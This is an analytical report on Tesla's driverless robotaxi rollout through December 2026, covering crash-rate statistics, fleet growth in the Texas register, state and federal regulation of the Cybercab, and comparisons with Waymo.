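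Tesla's mileage is growing quickly. It rose from 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July to more than a million on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't make clear whether this included supervised driving. All of it could be driverless, since growth at the rate seen between early September and late October would have produced about 9 million unsupervised miles by then. Even so, 10 million is only 4% of the way to 250 million, and Waymo has driven over 200 million.

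Tesla can shorten the wait by spending money on more taxis. If each taxi drives 100 miles a day, 2,000 of them would take nearly three and a half years to cover 250 million miles, and 20,000 would take about four months. But Tesla would have to put the 20,000 on the road before it had the proof. In practice, a company has to expand on weaker evidence, such as its record on less serious crashes, and stop if that record turns bad.

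### Ordinary crashes

Minor crashes are common enough to test much sooner. Tesla estimates that the average American driver has one every 229,000 miles, so by the rule of three, about 690,000 miles without one would show that Tesla's cars do no worse. The cars passed that distance in August, but they had crashed along the way.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes over nearly 2 million miles in NHTSA's data through September. One crash put someone in the hospital. The rate is about one crash every 83,000 miles, though allowing for chance, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56,000 to 130,000. At the human rate, Tesla would have had about nine crashes. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, but a difference in what the two figures count could explain some or all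 of it.

The newsletter also concludes that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than miles, but Tesla's mileage announcements suggest the opposite. Crashes rose from three a month in May, June and July to nine in August and six in September, but the cars had 18 crashes in roughly their first million miles and six in the next million, so the rate fell by about two thirds. If the true rate hadn't changed, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. September's rate, about one crash per 160,000 miles, is also too uncertain to distinguish from the human rate of one per 229,000. The evidence of improvement comes from a single month and relies on Tesla's round mileage numbers.

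The Cybercab crashed eight times in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Without the Cybercab's mileage, nobody outside Tesla can calculate its crash rate or compare it with the Model Y's.

Tesla's safety claims also depend on definitions. On the July earnings call, its AI chief cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). NHTSA's data shows driverless crashes in each of the three months around that call, so "notable" must exclude some collisions. Even by Tesla's definition, the record would only show, with about 95% confidence under the rule of three, that notable incidents happen less than once every 127,000 miles.

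A low crash rate may not be enough for a large fleet, because the public notices individual crashes rather than the rate. Electrek argued in May that thousands of driverless Teslas would crash often enough to make headlines and provoke regulators. If 5,000 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would have about six crashes a day at the average rate through September, or three at September's rate. Most would be scrapes, but Tesla would have to be able to explain them. Only better engineering can reduce the number of crashes without keeping the fleet small.

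### Why the comparisons go wrong

Human drivers seldom report the kind of scrapes that Tesla has to. If the statistics include only half of human drivers' minor collisions, the true human figure would be one every 115,000 miles. Tesla's record through September would still look worse than that, but its record for September alone would look better. Whether the robotaxis are safer than people in minor crashes therefore depends on how many human collisions go unreported, which nobody knows well.

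Crash rates also depend on the type of road. A driver who crashes once every 200,000 miles in town and once every million miles on freeways would crash once every 385,000 miles overall if she did 60% of her driving on freeways. She would appear nearly twice as safe as if she drove only in town, without being any better at driving. Tesla's robotaxis work mostly on city streets, so a national average for human drivers is probably too strict a comparison for them.

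The same average probably makes FSD, the software in customers' cars, look safer than it is. Motorhead notes that only 42% of the miles in Tesla's October safety report were off the highway, up from 36% a year earlier. Tesla says FSD has about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, but that figure comes from cars with a driver who can prevent crashes, and a driverless taxi has no such driver.

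Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA in June of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data. Its letter also quotes former Tesla employees who labeled video from customers' cars and saw the cars hit a concrete wall or nearly strike children. Those accounts are disturbing, but they are weak evidence of how often the cars fail, because people who review difficult clips for a living will see many failures even if failures are rare.

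Tesla occasionally publishes total mileage for its robotaxis and files crash reports with NHTSA. Waymo publishes its driverless miles by city, its crashes by severity, and estimates of how often human drivers crash in the same places. Outsiders can therefore check Waymo's calculations and question its choice of benchmark. To do the same for Tesla, they would need monthly driverless miles for each city and car model. Tesla must already have these numbers, so it could quickly remove this obstacle by publishing them.

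### Musk's 10 billion miles

In January 2026 Musk wrote on X that Tesla needed roughly 10 billion miles of training data for safe unsupervised driving. He was estimating how much driving the software must learn from before it can handle rare situations. His figure is 40 times the 250 million miles in the calculation above, but those miles would be for testing the finished product.

Tesla can collect training data from customers who supervise FSD, an advantage no rival can easily match. Those supervised miles can't prove that the car is safe alone, since the customers correct some of its mistakes. Musk's figure of 10 billion miles is best read as a guess about what Tesla's own method requires, not a threshold for every driverless car. Waymo, using different sensors and detailed maps, opened its driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 after roughly 20 million miles of testing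 on public roads.

No US regulator requires a company to reach any of these mileages. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reports that NHTSA acknowledged in August that it has no performance requirements for software that replaces a human driver. Cathy Chase, the president of Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that "there's no evidence yet" that autonomous vehicles are safe. Her claim is close to right for Tesla but too strong for Waymo, which has a long record and publishes it in detail.

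Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes federal plans for requirements on how autonomous cars behave on the road. As a first step, according to the federal regulatory agenda, NHTSA would ask for comments on how to assess the cars with "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests. NHTSA is also working with technical experts on performance standards over the next three years. Such tests could eventually let Tesla show that its cars are competent without waiting for them to drive hundreds of millions of miles, but they won't arrive in time for Musk's deadline. Until then, Tesla decides for itself when its cars are safe enough, and it will bear much of the cost if it is wrong.

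### Staff, chargers and stuck cars

In April Musk said safety validation was the limiting factor for expansion, but he also described cars getting stuck. The number of remote staff a company needs depends on how often its cars send requests for help and how long each request takes to handle.

Waymo has about 70 people on duty to help 3,000 cars, so each car can get at most 1.4 minutes of attention per hour when all of them are on the road. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 cars would need about 230 people on duty. If each car needed six minutes an hour, the fleet would need 1,000 people on duty, or about 4,200 employees working 40-hour weeks to cover every hour of the day. Tesla could afford either, but the larger staff would cancel out much of what it saves by not paying drivers. Tesla won't disclose how much help its cars need, so outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer to its actual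 needs.

Tesla's remote staff sometimes have to drive the cars, and they have crashed five of them, three since the driverless service began in January, according to the newsletter Motorhead. In four of the five crashes, the car had stopped or couldn't go on by itself. Motorhead notes that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a remote driver at the controls. That is to be expected of Waymo, whose remote staff aren't allowed to drive. Still, Tesla's crashes show that its cars get into situations they can't get out of alone. Motorhead concedes that this doesn't disqualify them from Level 4, which only requires a car to bring itself to a safe stop. But a car can stop safely in a traffic lane and still block other vehicles.

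Stuck cars are a particular problem for emergency crews. In July the Department of Transportation told the industry to stop driverless cars from interfering with police, fire trucks and ambulances, and called a car that can't deal with them safely "a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. If remote help fails, somebody has to go to the car. An employee can drive a Model Y away, but a Cybercab has no steering wheel, and the Austin Fire Department has warned that a stalled one could be harder to clear from a street. Its firefighters have learned to move the car with the touchscreen.

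The cars also need charging and cleaning. A Cybercab uses about 165 watt-hours per mile and can go about 290 miles on a full battery. At 150 miles a day, and with some charge kept in reserve, it would need charging roughly every day and a half, so a fleet of 10,000 would need between 6,000 and 7,000 charges a day. Tesla plans to charge the cars wirelessly, but the current model has a port for a fast-charging cable, which a person or machine has to plug in. If each visit took an attendant ten minutes, including a quick cleaning, about 140 people on eight-hour shifts could handle all of them, a small expense for a fleet that size. Finding enough parking and electrical capacity near the passengers may take longer than hiring the staff.

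Morgan Stanley analysts estimated in late 2025 that Tesla's robotaxis cost $0.81 per mile to run, compared with $1.43 for Waymo's. Tesla is aiming for less than $0.30 with the Cybercab. If it gets close to that, it will be able to afford a lot of inefficiency.

Tesla could also leave some of the chores to owners. On the October earnings call, its engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said the company was trying to get the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, partly to learn about ownership and fleet management. Dow (2026) objected in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that a buyer couldn't drive a Cybercab, and that Tesla didn't expect to have unsupervised software in customers' cars before mid-2027. Selling a few to owners this year would therefore save Tesla little work.

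### Does the software work anywhere?

If Tesla's software can drive anywhere without a survey of each city, a million safe miles in Austin should be evidence that it can drive safely in Tampa, and Tesla could start service there as soon as it had cars, chargers and staff. If local differences matter a lot, Tesla has to test each area separately.

The rule of three gives an estimate of how much testing that difference adds. Tesla would need to drive about 300,000 miles in a new city without a serious error to be confident that such errors happen there less than once every 100,000 miles. That would take five months with 20 test cars each driving 100 miles a day, or 15 days with 200 cars. A company could finish this kind of validation fairly quickly by buying more test cars, as long as the cars pass. After each serious error, engineers would have to fix the software, and the cars would have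 to repeat some or all of the miles.

The truth is probably between the two. Lane keeping and braking for pedestrians should carry over well from one city to another. Handling school zones, where speed limits apply only at certain hours, carries over less well, and so does handling odd intersections and airport stopping rules. Musk's plan to release unsupervised driving to customers area by area is sensible, but he would have less reason to do it that way if the software already worked anywhere.

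Tesla also has to do work unrelated to driving, such as choosing pickup points, finding places to park and charge the cars, and teaching local police and firefighters how to handle them. Better software won't remove the need for this work, but Tesla can do it in many cities at once if it pays for a team in each.

### What the states require

The states differ mostly in whether they accept a company's word that its cars are ready:

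| State | What a driverless taxi company needs | Tesla's position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | authorization from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), based on the company's own statements | authorized and operating |
| Florida | no state permit, but at least $1 million of liability insurance | operating |
| Arizona | a written certification, a plan for the police and a ride-hailing permit | ride-hailing permit since November 2025, no driverless service yet |
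| Nevada | certification with the DMV and a permit from the state's transportation authority | approved for Las Vegas, not yet open |
| California | separate permits from the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission | service with a driver only |

Since 28 May 2026, a company running driverless cars in Texas has had to declare that they can obey traffic law, record crash data and bring themselves to a safe stop if the system fails. It must also insure them, declare that they meet federal safety standards, and give the state a plan for first responders. Texas doesn't give the cars a driving test, but the DMV can suspend or revoke an authorization if they endanger the public, so the state exercises control mainly after the cars are on the road. Texas grants permission quickly and for the whole state, so Tesla chooses the boundaries of its zones there.

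Florida requires even less. Its law has allowed cars to drive with nobody inside since 2019 and stops cities from adding their own rules. Arizona and Nevada require more paperwork, but Tesla has had a ride-hailing permit in Arizona for over a year and has approval in Nevada, so something other than permission to carry passengers is probably delaying Tesla in both states.

California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and putting driverless cars into service. The Public Utilities Commission then decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Tesla has the DMV permit for testing with a driver, and the commission lets it carry passengers in cars with human drivers. Tesla has said that it uses drivers in the Bay Area while it waits for approval, but state officials said in 2025 that it hadn't applied for either of the driverless DMV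 permits. Motorhead noted that in late November 2026 Tesla still couldn't offer paid driverless rides in the state.

California has more than a tenth of the US population, so its rules seriously limit how many Americans Tesla can reach. But they do little to explain why Tesla missed the "dozen or so" states Musk named in April. Texas, Florida, Arizona and Nevada would make four, and several others, including Georgia and Tennessee, also have light rules. Tesla could legally have reached a dozen states, or come close, without California.

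### A car without a steering wheel

State permission won't help the Cybercab much if the car breaks federal law. NHTSA sets safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, without needing the agency's approval before sale. NHTSA investigates when a certified vehicle appears not to comply. Manufacturers can therefore start selling at once, but Tesla could build thousands of cars before learning whether NHTSA accepts them.

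NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put the first ones into commercial service. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened the audit, says the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable to the car. One of those standards requires the brakes to be operated by a foot control, and the Cybercab has no brake pedal.

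A week later the agency issued a special order with 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. The penalty for failing to answer fully and truthfully is up to $139 million (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). The agency asked about mirrors, and about turn signals that switch off when the steering wheel turns back. It also asked whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to get through certification. If Tesla did, removing them could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

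Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer and got until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's answer is a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential business information. Tesla's position is that the Cybercab already complies and needs no exemption. Its argument is probably that a rule about a driver's foot can't apply to a car with no driver. That is sensible, since a brake pedal would be useless in a car without a driver's seat. It is less clear that the argument is legally sound, because the standard uses the word "shall" and NHTSA insists that existing standards remain in force until it changes them.

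Zoox made much the same argument in 2022. After a standoff of about two years, it gave up and applied for an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). NHTSA granted one in the summer of 2026 for up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. Tesla would rather not apply because Musk wants to build Cybercabs by the millions, and the cap allows only 2,500 a year. The cap would hardly have mattered in 2026, though, because Tesla had registered only about 1,200 Cybercabs in Texas by early December. The wait for an exemption would have hurt it more.

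Tesla has some reason to expect a better outcome than Zoox got. In June the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). The proposal is one of eight rule changes NHTSA has under way. Moravy told investors that Tesla had "a great relationship" with the head of NHTSA and had been open with the agency about the Cybercab for years. But manufacturers must meet the standards in force when they build a car, so a new rule wouldn't automatically make the earlier Cybercabs legal, though NHTSA might choose not to take action over them once the rule has changed.

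The audit covers the vehicle, not how well it drives. A Cybercab that drove perfectly could still fail for lack of a pedal, and passing wouldn't show that its software was good. If NHTSA ruled against the Cybercab, Tesla could keep expanding with the Model Y, which has all the usual controls, but growth would be more expensive.

### School zones

NHTSA's other inquiry that autumn was about driving, and it covered both models. On 23 September the agency received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. On 9 October it opened a file to decide whether to investigate. Headlines such as Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) make this sound further along than it is. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving the petition to decide, which puts the deadline around 21 January 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA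 weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). If it grants the petition, it will open a formal investigation, which can end in a recall.

The evidence so far is thin. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes or injuries. Three of the four are social media videos that came with the petition, and the fourth may be the petition itself. The document also estimates the fleet at 1,000 cars, which Lambert calls the first federal number for its size. NHTSA had given the same estimate five weeks earlier for Cybercabs alone, so the figure looks more like a round guess than a count.

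The allegation is still plausible, because Tesla had already told the Austin police that keeping up with traffic was safer than sticking to the speed limit. That argument has some merit on a busy main road but is much weaker outside a school, where the limit is low because children may run into the street. Tesla could presumably fix the problem with a software update, if the car can tell when a school zone is active.

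Waymo has trouble near schools too. Federal regulators are examining nearly 2,900 of its cars because some continued to pass stopped school buses illegally after a software fix, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Waymo has kept operating during the investigation, so a similar one wouldn't necessarily stop Tesla from expanding.

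## How far had the service spread by December 2026?

By 5 December 2026, Tesla was running driverless taxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida. On the day of the Tel Aviv speech, it had about 30 such cars in three cities, all in Texas. Texas alone now had nearly 2,000 Teslas on its register of driverless vehicles. But in October the service drove only about a seventh as many miles as Waymo, and in December 48 states still had no driverless Tesla service.

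### Five new cities

| City | Driverless service since (2026) | Service area in early December (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | January | 690 |
| Dallas | 18 April | 150 |
| Houston | 18 April | 254 |
| Miami | 3 July | 59 |
| Orlando | 21 July | 26 |
| Tampa | 21 July | 24 |
| Fort Worth | 2 November | 144 |
| San Antonio | 9 November | 274 |

These zones cover 1,621 square miles in total, 93% of it in Texas. The three Florida zones together cover 109 square miles, less than half the area of the Austin zone in April. According to Lambert, the Miami zone that Tesla mapped in July covered mostly West Miami and a strip toward Doral and Sweetwater. Tesla's largest zone is still the San Francisco Bay Area, at 1,096 square miles, but every car there has a driver.

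In January Tesla had promised seven new markets by the end of June, which TechSpot lists as Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas. Tesla opened in Dallas and Houston on time, in Miami three days late, and in Orlando and Tampa three weeks late. Those delays are trivial by the standards of Musk's other dates, but Phoenix and Las Vegas still hadn't opened more than five months after the deadline. Tesla reached seven new markets by adding Fort Worth and San Antonio, which weren't on the list and are in Texas, where it already operated.

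Las Vegas would have started very small in any case. Tesla asked Nevada for permission to run up to 5,000 cars there, but in August the regulator allowed 10, with a speed cap of 45 mph and no airport pickups (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*). Tesla generally had more permission than it used, but Nevada was a partial exception. Tesla could have opened there with 10 cars, as it had opened in Houston with two, but it couldn't have built a useful service with them.

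Tesla also changed what it offered in its existing cities. It put the Cybercab into service in Austin on 3 September, with 45 registered in Texas. On 12 November it moved all eight cities to round-the-clock operation. It opened Cybercab rides to the public in Dallas on 19 November, meeting the November date that its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, had given in October. According to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's shareholder meeting, Miami was due to get Cybercabs in December, with Las Vegas and Arizona to follow.

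### From 59 registered cars to 1,958

Texas has kept an official list of driverless vehicles since late May, so that list is the best public record of Tesla's growth. The last column shows how long the number would have taken to double at the average rate since the previous row.

| Date in 2026 | Teslas on the Texas register | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 59 | |
| 3 September | about 420 | 30 days |
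| 21 October | 811 | 51 days |
| 10 November | 1,302 | 29 days |
| 4 December | 1,958 | 41 days |

In late May Waymo had nearly 14 times as many cars on the register as Tesla. Tesla's number doubled about every 35 days over the whole period, and on 10 November it passed Waymo, which had 1,297 cars. Waymo soon retook the lead but lost it again on 17 November, when Tesla had 1,507 cars to Waymo's 1,321, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

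The register records paperwork, though, and Tesla files it in batches. The number of registered Cybercabs stayed at 573 from the end of October until 17 November, when Tesla added 200 in one afternoon. It added another 285 on 26 November, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). Those two days account for about three quarters of the increase between 10 November and 4 December, so a growth rate measured over a few weeks depends heavily on which batches it includes.

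The mix of cars changed too. Between 21 October and 10 November, Tesla roughly doubled its registered Model Ys, from 362 to more than 700, as it opened Fort Worth and San Antonio. After that it added almost only Cybercabs. By 4 December it had 1,224 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys registered. The public could ride in Cybercabs only in Austin and Dallas, so passengers in the other six cities could not yet use most of the new cars.

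### How many of them carry passengers?

A registered car may not be in service yet. Shortly before the Dallas launch, a video showed more than 50 Cybercabs parked in a lot there, with more on a transporter nearby.

Hale reports that riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs on the register in late November, or 47%. Tesla had registered 285 of those cars only three days before the article appeared. Excluding them raises the share to 63%, and also excluding the batch registered on 17 November raises it to 83%. These two higher figures are upper limits, because the 518 may include some of the excluded cars. This suggests that most Cybercabs reach the road within a few weeks of registration. A sighting shows only that a car worked at least once, so none of these percentages gives the share in service on a particular day.

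Mileage is a better guide to the size of the active fleet. In its best week up to late October, Tesla's driverless fleet covered 558,000 miles across all its cities, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Waymo's 3,000 or so cars average about 185 miles a day each. At that rate, Tesla would have needed about 430 cars. At 100 miles a day, it would have needed about 800, close to the 811 it had registered in Texas at the time, though some of the miles were in Florida. The active fleet in mid-October was probably between 430 and 800 cars, or 14 to 27 times the 30 in May.

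Nearly four fifths of the miles were in Austin, where Tesla reported 438,000 for the week ending 18 October. If the 558,000 refers to the same week, the five other cities then open shared 120,000 miles, or about 24,000 each, enough for only about 20 to 35 cars per city. In late October, the volunteer project Robotaxi Tracker had identified 34 driverless Model Ys in Houston, which fits this estimate well, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*.

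The fleet has grown since. Tesla's total rose from about 3.3 million driverless miles on 21 October to 10 million on 2 December, if all 10 million were driverless. Tesla's announcement left that unclear, but 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) describes them all as driverless and attributes the figure to the company's Robotaxi safety report. The increase averages 1.1 million miles a week, twice the October record. At Waymo's daily mileage per car, that would take about 860 cars.

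The same safety report counts no injuries from 22 January to 18 October. That is hard to reconcile with federal crash data through September, in which the newsletter Motorhead found a driverless crash that put someone in the hospital. Tesla may define injuries more narrowly, or count only crashes it considers its own fault. Either way, its totals need checking against other records where possible.

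### Getting a ride in the autumn

Nobody seems to have repeated Reuters' April test of waiting times in Austin. The available evidence is a handful of reviews and some calculations.

The reviews from September were much like those from spring. The Verge found the Cybercab's ride smooth but complained of long waits, awkward drop-off spots and hesitant driving. CNBC reported that passengers had waited too long, been let out in the wrong place or had trouble with the doors. These accounts may be out of date, because Tesla's weekly mileage roughly doubled between September and mid-October. Some of the waits may also have been specifically for a Cybercab, and there were only a few dozen at the time.

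Waits in Austin should be shorter than in spring, when Tesla had about 50 cars for 244 square miles, or about five square miles per car. The October mileage suggests 340 to 630 cars there, which would be one or two square miles per car in today's zone. Waiting times vary with the square root of the area per car, so they should have fallen by between a third and a half if the same share of cars was free. A 25-minute wait would then be about 12 to 16 minutes, still longer than the eight minutes Uber quoted to Reuters in Dallas.

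Houston probably got worse by this measure. On 26 October Tesla enlarged the zone about tenfold. The old zone, far out in the northwestern suburbs, is now one tip of a long, thin area that runs southeast to downtown and Bellaire. Tesla had six driverless cars in Houston in May and 34 in October, so the area per car nearly doubled, and waits should have become about a third longer. The shape makes waits slightly longer still, because a car at one end is far from a passenger at the other. Riders may still be better off, because they can now get downtown, even if a taxi takes 15 minutes to arrive instead of 11.

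Lambert adds that inside the zones the cars keep to low-speed routes, largely avoid highways and stay out of areas that are harder to drive in. If so, the trip Reuters took across Dallas in spring would still have been slow in October, however many cars Tesla had added. A Cybercab has only two seats, so a family of three needs one of the 734 Model Ys.

### How long would a million cars take?

The 1,958 cars on the Texas register are 0.2% of the million self-driving Teslas that Musk once thought possible by the end of 2026. Florida provides no comparable list, but its three small zones can't change that percentage much.

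Going from 1,958 cars to a million takes about nine doublings. At 35 days each, that would take a little over ten months, putting the millionth car in mid-October 2027. Exponential growth makes a seemingly absurd target look close, which is presumably what Musk means when he says such things happen slowly and then all at once.

The same data also support a much slower forecast. Tesla registered about 27 cars a day between 10 November and 4 December, and at that rate it would take about a century to reach a million. The two methods give similar figures for 31 December, about 2,700 and 3,300 registered cars, so registrations over the rest of this year won't show which method is more accurate.

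Tesla has kept up the faster pattern of growth. On the July earnings call, Elluswamy said the company expected to continue growing "at such a large rate through the rest of this year", as Compton reported. Total mileage was then 380,000, and it grew by an average of about 19% a week to reach 10 million by 2 December. Tesla's forecast was right on this narrower point, again assuming that all 10 million miles were driverless.

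If nothing else stops the fleet from doubling every 35 days, manufacturing will. Tesla's Cybercab line has an installed capacity of more than 125,000 cars a year, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. That is about 2,400 a week, far more than Tesla has been registering, so the factory need not limit growth this winter. But by late March 2027, when the fleet would reach about 16,000, doubling at that pace would require 2,400 new cars a week. From then on, a line building 125,000 cars a year would need nearly eight more years to bring the fleet to a million. The last doubling, from 500,000 to a million, would take half a million cars in five weeks, more than the 464,391 that all of Tesla's factories built in the third quarter.

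Tesla is trying to raise the limit. 凤凰网 reports that the company plans to stop making the Cybertruck in Texas by late summer 2027 to free space for the Cybercab, and to spend €3 billion expanding its site near Berlin, including a plant that could build up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029. Neither plan helps in 2027, and the only quick way to reach a million cars is still to use customers' own.

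Tesla could hit other limits sooner. Cybercabs make up 63% of its registered fleet in Texas and nearly all of the fleet's recent growth, while federal regulators are still examining whether the car is legal without a brake pedal. Demand might also become a constraint at a million cars, though it isn't at 2,000. At Waymo's rate of about 24 rides per car per day, a million taxis would need 24 million rides a day, or one for every 14 Americans. A Pew survey found that 70% of US adults are uncomfortable with driverless cars, according to Arab News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026). Many would presumably get used to them, as passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco have, but probably not all within ten months.

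### Tesla and Waymo

In late October a chart showed Tesla ahead of Waymo in Austin, with 438,000 driverless miles in a week against 406,000. Musk replied on X that the race "was never a real contest". Lambert points out that the chart compared Tesla's best week ever with Waymo's weekly average for April through June, because Waymo publishes its figures about three months after each quarter ends. If Waymo had grown by more than 8% in Austin since spring, it was still ahead that week. But Tesla's Austin mileage had just risen by 30% in seven days, so any lead Waymo still had was probably about to disappear.

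Nationally the companies were much further apart:

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| US cities with driverless rides | 8 | 15 |
| States | 2 | 8 |
| Cars on the Texas register, 17 November | 1,507 | 1,321 |
| National fleet | not published | more than 3,000 (first half of 2026) |
| Paid rides per week | not published | more than 500,000 |
| Driverless miles in a week | 558,000 (best week to late October) | 3.9 million (average, April–June) |
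| Total driverless miles | 10 million (2 December) | 271.3 million (30 June) |

The number of Waymo cities comes from Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026) gives the number as about a dozen, so sources evidently count cities differently. The number of states comes from Ehsan. Waymo's national fleet figure is old, and the December number was probably higher, since its Texas fleet more than doubled between May and November.

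Waymo drove seven times as many miles as Tesla in these figures. It drove more miles a week in each of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area than Tesla did across its whole network. If Tesla's average of 1.1 million miles a week since late October is right, Waymo's spring figure is now only about 3.5 times Tesla's, though Waymo has presumably grown as well.

Tesla doesn't publish its number of driverless rides. Waymo drives about eight miles per paid ride, including empty miles. At the same ratio, Tesla would have given about 70,000 rides in its best October week and perhaps 140,000 a week in November. These estimates are generous, because a company that has just started service in a city probably drives more empty miles per ride than one that has been there for years.

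Tesla is catching up with Waymo in Texas, where its registered fleet grew by 1,465 cars between 28 May and 17 November, compared with 744 for Waymo. In the other states where Waymo operates, Tesla has hardly begun.

### Was it "widespread"?

On the weakest reading of the word, any driverless service outside Texas, Musk needed only 46 days. Tesla opened in Miami on 3 July.

The "dozen or so" states he had named in April are out of reach. Tesla had two on 5 December. Even if it opened in both Arizona and Nevada before New Year's Eve, it would have four. A target from an earlier round gives a sense of the delay. In October 2025 Musk expected to be in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas by the end of that year, and Tesla's eighth driverless city opened on 9 November 2026, more than ten months late. (Dallas and Fort Worth belong to the same metropolitan area, so a strict count is seven, or eight with the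 Bay Area and its drivers.)

About 16% of Americans live in Texas or Florida, but far fewer live inside a service area. If the service areas average about 3,000 people per square mile, roughly the density of urban Austin, they contain just under 5 million people, or 1.4% of the country. Parts of Miami and Houston are much denser, so the true figure could plausibly be twice that, which would still be far below the half of the population that Musk had promised for 2025.

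It is harder to judge whether people inside the zones can usually get a ride. In Austin, they can probably get one much more often than in April. For Orlando and San Antonio, no outsider has published records of enough ride attempts to tell.

Customers' own cars don't drive unsupervised anywhere, so on that reading the forecast had failed well before December.

The service still could not fairly be called widespread in early December. Almost no American cities had driverless Teslas, though Austin had more than someone who had read only Musk's critics in May would have expected.

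### How the promise moved

By autumn Musk and his executives were making different promises. On the 21 October earnings call, shareholders holding about 1.1 million shares asked when customers' cars would drive unsupervised. Elluswamy said this would happen in the second quarter of 2027, and only inside the Robotaxi zones, Lambert reported. An owner in Ohio therefore can't use unsupervised driving there until Tesla opens a zone in the state, so the slow spread of the taxis now delays the private cars as well.

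Tesla also promised on that call to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026. In November it began inviting people to buy one for $29,990, plus $299 a month for the software. By the shareholder meeting on 3 December, the target had changed to "a few" cars in December and wider sales in 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

Musk gave a sensible reason for expanding slowly. Tesla's staff move a Cybercab remotely when it gets stuck, and the software that would let owners do this isn't finished. He said it would be dangerous to give everyone on the internet that ability, and added, "We have to be careful about the expansion", Ehsan reports. Musk also expected Tesla to keep the vast majority of Cybercabs.

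At the same meeting he said he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027. trend.at reports that he said he would be "shocked" if it didn't, but also that its availability would depend on regulators. Both remarks can be sincere, because one is about what the software can do and the other is about what Tesla will risk in public. The Tel Aviv forecast, by contrast, was about a service that people could use by a date that was now four weeks away.

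Regulators' handling of the version of the software that still needs a driver gives some idea of how long they might take to approve the driverless one. In January Musk expected Europe and China to approve the version with a driver in February. In December, 刘 reports, he hoped for approval across the European Union and in China by the end of the month. By then nine of the EU's 27 countries had allowed it. Removing the driver is a much bigger request, and Tesla would need permission from nearly every government in the world within a year for "everywhere on Earth" to mean a service.
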